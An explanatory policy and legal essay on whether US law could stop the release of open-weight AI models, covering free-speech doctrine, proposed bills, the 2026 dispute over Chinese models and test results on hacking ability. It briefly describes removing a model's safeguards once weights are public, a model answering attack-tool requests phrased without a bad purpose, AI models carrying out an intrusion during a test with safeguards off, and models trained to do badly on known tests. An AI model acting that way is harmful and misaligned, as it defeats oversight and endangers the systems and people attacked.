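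The Seattle company might do better to focus its case on researchers, who download weights to study how a model represents facts, look for hidden faults and check other laboratories' claims. Who receives a file matters under both the Second Circuit's ruling in the DVD case and the Third Circuit's 2026 test for functional code. The company's case would therefore be stronger if it released the weights with a technical paper and could show that scientists had learned from its earlier models, and weaker if nearly everyone ran the model just to get work done.

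It could also argue that a ban restricts its users' speech. People use AI models to write essays, translate speeches and draw political cartoons, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects what they create. A law can violate free speech by targeting the tools of expression, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used. But that tax singled out the press, while a rule about hacking ability would not single out any kind of speaker. Users could also write the same essays with a hosted model, unless they needed privacy or wanted answers that hosted models refuse to give.

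Even if weights are speech, a court would probably apply only intermediate scrutiny to a rule aimed at their function, as the Second Circuit did in the DVD case. A narrow rule would be more likely to survive than a broad one. Johns Hopkins University told Commerce in 2024 that any control on open weights should be limited to severe threats, such as biological ones. It did not recommend controls at the time but wanted the government to prepare them.

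The government may be able to require some forms of advance approval even for speech that the First Amendment covers. Mark and Scher describe a ban on unapproved open releases as an "administrative prior restraint", in which officials review a product under a general licensing scheme. They contrast this with a "classic" prior restraint, such as an order forbidding research on a chosen subject. They expect courts to accept a well-designed approval system even if the First Amendment protects the model, because the developer would have procedural safeguards.

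The Supreme Court required those safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It said that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the film is unprotected. The June letter to Anthropic contained no such guarantees. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. These protections would slow the government somewhat, but they would reduce the risk that a court strikes down the whole system over its first refusal.

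### What new laws would add

Mark and Scher examine two kinds of law that Congress could pass. One, an approval law, would let an agency decide whether a company may train a model, release its weights or offer it as a hosted service. They compare it to licensing aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. The company would have to argue that the model was safe before development began, so officials would not have to rely on a blog post a week before release.

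Such a law would fill the main gap in the existing powers. The Seattle company would need permission to publish even if every recipient was American, and neither the definition of an export nor section 734.7 would matter. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to act, partly because courts applying the major questions doctrine expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic or political importance. They also warn that ordinary agency procedures may be too slow for AI.

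Their other proposal borrows from the Atomic Energy Act. Agencies could classify certain AI research, even if private researchers produced it without government help, and publishing it would carry consequences similar to publishing other classified information. This would cover the training methods that the Invention Secrecy Act misses when nobody applies for a patent. But unless the law also applied to weights, the Seattle company could keep its method secret as ordered and still post the model on Monday.

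Mark and Scher acknowledge that classifying research would face the harder constitutional test. It would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They suggest that the outcome may depend on whether the government can convince a court that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) poses such a threat. Immediacy would be difficult to prove for a paper on training methods, because a reader would need time, chips and engineers to build a dangerous model from it. Weights are closer to an immediate threat, because a user with suitable hardware can run them the same day.

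Members of Congress introduced several narrower bills in 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set national standards for transparency, auditing and the reporting of potentially catastrophic incidents. Its requirements would vary with the developer's size and include risk-management plans and continuing assessments. These duties could give officials better information before a release but would not give them the power to forbid one.

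The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require leading developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency. A developer can easily do this for a model it hosts, but not for an open-weight model once other people have copies. A duty that covered every copy would effectively ban open releases of the most advanced models. If the duty covered only the copies that a developer runs itself, the Seattle company could comply and still lose control of the model on Monday. Congress would need to state which copies the duty covers, since a court might hesitate to read a publication ban into a law about shutdown controls.

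Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department. If the Seattle company discovered the hacking ability on the Wednesday before the release, its report would not be due until the following Wednesday, when the weights would already be public. All three bills were still proposals in August 2026.

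## Arguments for and against restricting open-weight models

Even if Congress gave officials clear authority to stop the Seattle company from posting its weights, they would have to decide whether using it would do more good than harm. American officials, companies and researchers argued over that question throughout the second half of 2026, mostly because of models from China.

### The dispute of summer 2026

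In 2025, the Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese developers' models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). Two new models revived the idea. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and in mid-July Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which one independent index ranked third in the world. Moonshot at first offered K3 only as a hosted model and promised to publish the weights on 27 July.

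On 20 July Axios reported that the Trump administration was again seeking to limit American use of Chinese models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials were considering limits on government purchases, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure instead of an outright ban. Later that week Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Uren reported that Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

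On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies, including Microsoft and Meta, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models. The letter did not directly mention China, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. OpenAI joined after the first day, but Anthropic did not sign.

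Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that he also opposed a ban, which he considered protectionist and ineffective. He was more concerned about chip exports to China, distillation, and weak safety testing of both open and closed models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, noted that the companies opposing a ban had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Replit, a software company that signed the letter, builds its products on other developers' models. Closed developers also have a stake, because cheap open models take their customers.

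The administration's voluntary review framework left out open models, which Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University attributes partly to this campaign. But on 4 August officials told AI executives that they might add open models later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

By November the government had still not banned Chinese models. According to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that the committees recommended banning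 Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also wanted the government to support American open models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Both sides rely on estimates of the gap between the best open models and the best closed ones. Testers usually find an older closed model that scores about as well as a new open one and count the months between their releases.

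*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from beginner exercises to work for specialists with more than ten years of experience. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it had few simulated networks. None of the networks had staff trying to stop the attack.

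The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. It found in May that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. In October, it used a separate index of hacking ability to assess GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, according to its *Open-weight models*.

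| Tester and date (2026) | What it measured | Open model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
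| CAISI, July | Hacking ability | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The tests differ too much for the October figure to show that the gap is widening. AISI found that the gap, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had narrowed.

The gap between open and closed models may be larger than public tests suggest, because developers can train for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private.

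The House committees think the gap has closed in some areas. They cite an American developer's September report that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But their example implies a gap of about five months, only slightly shorter than Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3. The example also concerns only one skill, and the American developer may compete with Z.ai.

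An average lag can hide sudden jumps. AISI warned that its results do not predict how soon open models will match the large advances Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, which measures how well they can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57 percent. Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

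### The case for restriction

Nobody can recall published weights, so AISI describes the risk from an open release of a dangerous model as "persistent and irreversible". When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If officials delay a release instead, they can still allow it later.

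The companies behind the July letter answered that people can also steal or misuse closed models, and that outsiders may not notice. That month's intrusion at Hugging Face supports their argument, since OpenAI's own models carried it out while running with some safeguards turned off for a test. But OpenAI still controlled those models and could stop them.

Officials can't decide which releases to stop on the basis of irreversibility alone, because releasing a harmless translation model is just as irreversible. Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" argument in the *Progressive* case had the same weakness. Officials also need evidence that a particular model makes serious harm more likely, which they can get only by testing it before its release.

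Supporters of restriction also point out that anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. The House committees say this costs a few thousand dollars in computing time. The safeguards may already be weak. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tests that asked it to build attack tools without stating a bad purpose.

MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press, replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distilling their abilities into a new model. He thinks developers should include safeguards even if some users will remove them. His comparison understates the difference between open and closed models, because a company that hosts a model can refuse a fine-tuning request or close an account. He is right that safeguards still have some value, since many people will use the model unmodified.

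Supporters of restriction also argue that some abilities help attackers more than defenders. The signatories of the July letter said broad access gives defenders the tools they need, but Amodei thought it "at least as likely" that attackers would benefit more.

Neither side's argument can hold in every field. A software company that finds a flaw before attackers do can fix it for all its customers, and AI is already helping to find flaws. In July the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, disclosed 442 flaws in three days, probably all found by AI tools. Quick fixes are less common in biology. If a model helps someone make a more dangerous virus, health officials may need months to produce and distribute a vaccine.

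There is still little evidence of real harm from open models. The House committees point to South Korea, where hackers broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool that used a DeepSeek model. This suggests that criminals use open models, but not that the attack would have failed without one. MacCarthy describes an experiment in which a Chinese open model without safeguards answered a researcher who asked how to make poliovirus, but he does not say whether the answer was correct. CAISI's biology test likewise measured how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were accurate.

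Even software fixes can help attackers for a while. Open-source developers often publish a fix before users receive the update, and a skilled reader can work out from the fix what was wrong. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers could respond by sending fixes to users sooner after publishing them, but a hospital with old equipment may not be able to install updates so quickly.

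AISI calls the months before open models catch up a "preparation time" for defenders. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software. If open models took five months to match it, those organisations had until September to find and fix their weaknesses. They would have had no preparation time if an American company had published the weights of an equally capable model in April.

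This is a better argument for restriction than the general danger of open models, because it concerns something a national rule could achieve. The preparation time exists largely because the leading American developers keep their best models closed, and a rule could preserve it if one of them decided to release its model weights. Blocking the release of a model no better than GLM-5.2 would achieve almost nothing, since anyone can already download GLM-5.2.

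### The case against restriction

Many opponents of a ban doubt that a national rule would keep dangerous abilities from anyone. By the end of July, people anywhere could download the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If the United States had stopped its companies from publishing similar models, their users could have switched to the Chinese ones.

Many Americans had already switched to open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models. In August, 60 percent of American use on the service went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical of American users, but the figure leaves out people who run models on their own computers.

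MacCarthy answers that the government can still make dangerous models harder to get. Most people download weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and those companies are subject to American law. He compares a ban to laws on guns and copyright, which reduce harmful conduct even though some people break them. He also wants the United States to work with China on dangerous models and to make safety review a condition of selling in the American market.

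The large size of leading models makes a ban easier to enforce, because most people who want to run one have to rent the chips. But this advantage fades as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models within a year or less. A ban that works on businesses may also miss the few people most determined to cause harm, especially if they are abroad.

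Pressure on a foreign developer doesn't necessarily stop it from publishing. Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, under its former name, Zhipu, when it released its 2026 models. Possible Chinese limits on open releases could matter more, but the American government doesn't control them.

Security teams may also need models they can run themselves. When hosted models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the July intrusion, it used GLM-5.2 agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, it didn't have to send sensitive data to another company.

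Closed developers could give approved defenders access with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That would help large organisations that apply in advance, but perhaps not a small company that discovers an attack and needs access immediately. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models and still met Hugging Face's needs, so the incident doesn't show that defenders need the most capable model in open form. Hugging Face could still have used GLM-5.2 under a rule that covered only models better than those already public.

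Open weights also help outsiders check a model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers without Z.ai's help. To test the capabilities of the American closed models, it used versions with some safeguards disabled, which outsiders normally can't get without the developer's cooperation. AISI says that some safety research also requires access to the weights.

Governments could give researchers private access to model weights without letting the public download them. But developers or officials would choose the researchers, and might exclude their critics. Open access doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a hidden fault either. The House committees warn that Chinese models may have security problems that ordinary tests miss, although Uren observes that this could be true of any AI system.

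Opponents also worry about how officials would use the power. Commerce turned off Anthropic's best models in June with a letter that gave no detailed reasons, and the administration has kept its later review framework secret. Theresa Payton, a White House technology official under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody clearly understood what would put a company's model "in the penalty box". A company that doesn't know what would get its model penalized has good reason to please officials rather than argue with them.

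Companies could also seek favouritism. Uren repeats a claim by a single anonymous Axios source that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies ask the administration to ban open models. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Still, officials who stopped a free model would help its paid competitors keep their customers.

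Officials may have good reason to keep the details of a hacking test secret, since developers could train their models to pass it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepts this but sees no reason to hide how the review works. In an August letter, senators asked the administration to explain its public process and standards for restricting models, and argued that clear rules would strengthen national security (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

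A restriction would also affect people with no interest in hacking or viruses. PYMNTS's *Microsoft and Nvidia Lead Push Against US Open-Source AI Restrictions* lists the commercial arguments in the July letter. Open weights let companies build on an advanced model without training one, choose a model suited to each task and avoid depending on one supplier. Anysphere, for example, built its own programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told the House committees that closed models gave it only "limited flexibility".

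Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models didn't perform equally well, and the estimates used the developers' advertised prices, but a small research group could run far more experiments with the cheaper models. Restricting open models may also hold back later research, since research on patent secrecy orders suggests that inventors build less on work they cannot see.

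The House committees warn that Chinese developers, supported by state money, could raise their low prices once companies depend on their models. They compare the models to the telecommunications equipment that small American carriers bought from Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap, and that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep its copy, although it may need a new licence for later versions.

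This concern about dependence is also a reason not to restrict American open models. If American companies can't publish competitive weights, more customers will use Chinese ones. Uren especially liked the committees' proposal to help build American alternatives.

### Between a ban and no rule

Some proposals would restrict particular releases while leaving most open models unrestricted. They borrow from the older secrecy systems but try to avoid some of those systems' faults.

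MacCarthy would require developers of open models to undergo the same safety review as developers of closed ones, and would ban models that fail. The National Security Agency's review of cryptography papers in the early 1980s was similar, but it was voluntary and its reviewers knew the field well. A mandatory review would need published standards, a deadline and a right to go to court, like the safeguards the Supreme Court required of film censors.

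Reviewers of the Seattle model should also test a version with its safeguards removed, because someone will probably make one within days of its release. CAISI left the safeguards trained into GLM-5.2 in place for its tests, so its results show only how the model behaved as published.

A developer could stage the release of a new model, offering it as a hosted service first and publishing the weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, though it planned to wait less than two weeks. A longer interval would give outsiders time to look for dangers and software companies time to fix the flaws the model finds in their products. The developer could also correct or withdraw the model during this period.

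A hosted stage would provide the kind of controlled access that officials wanted for the details of the bird flu papers. The Seattle company might spend three months letting hospitals, banks and software developers use its model to find their own weaknesses. It would lose some users because of the delay, especially if a competitor published first. Three months is also most of the four-month lag that AISI measured on short hacking tasks, so a foreign developer might publish a comparable model soon afterwards.

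A rule could apply only to models that show dangerous capabilities on a specified test, rather than to every large model. The Atomic Energy Act similarly limits its controls to one dangerous subject. A capability test would indicate danger more accurately than the computing-power thresholds in the 2025 export rule and China's draft.

If the threshold were half the available points on ExploitBench, only Mythos Preview would have been above it among the four models for which CAISI reported a score. The developers of the other three, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, could have published their models freely.

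A model's test score depends on how hard the testers try to get good results, and AISI thinks its own methods slightly underestimated the open models. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test. A fixed threshold becomes pointless once a foreign model passes it. A new law could raise the threshold when that happens, much as the 2025 export rule did for closed models, but it should compare models on the dangerous skill itself rather than on general ability.

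A law on model weights could follow Admiral Inman's 1979 proposal for cryptography by requiring court approval for each restriction and compensation for losses. For example, officials might be able to delay a model's release for 60 days if they went to a judge within the first ten days and used test results to show that the release would probably cause serious harm. The judge could examine secret evidence in private.

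Any extension should require a new decision by the judge. Agencies can have patent secrecy orders renewed without going to court. British public safety orders come closer to this standard because they lapse unless a minister confirms the danger.

If a government order delayed the release of a model that a company planned to give away, compensation would be hard to calculate. The company might lose investors or customers for related services, but it could struggle to prove how many. Inventors under patent secrecy orders also had difficulty proving their losses. Congress could instead set a fixed payment for each day of delay, large enough to give officials a reason to lift the order once the danger had passed.
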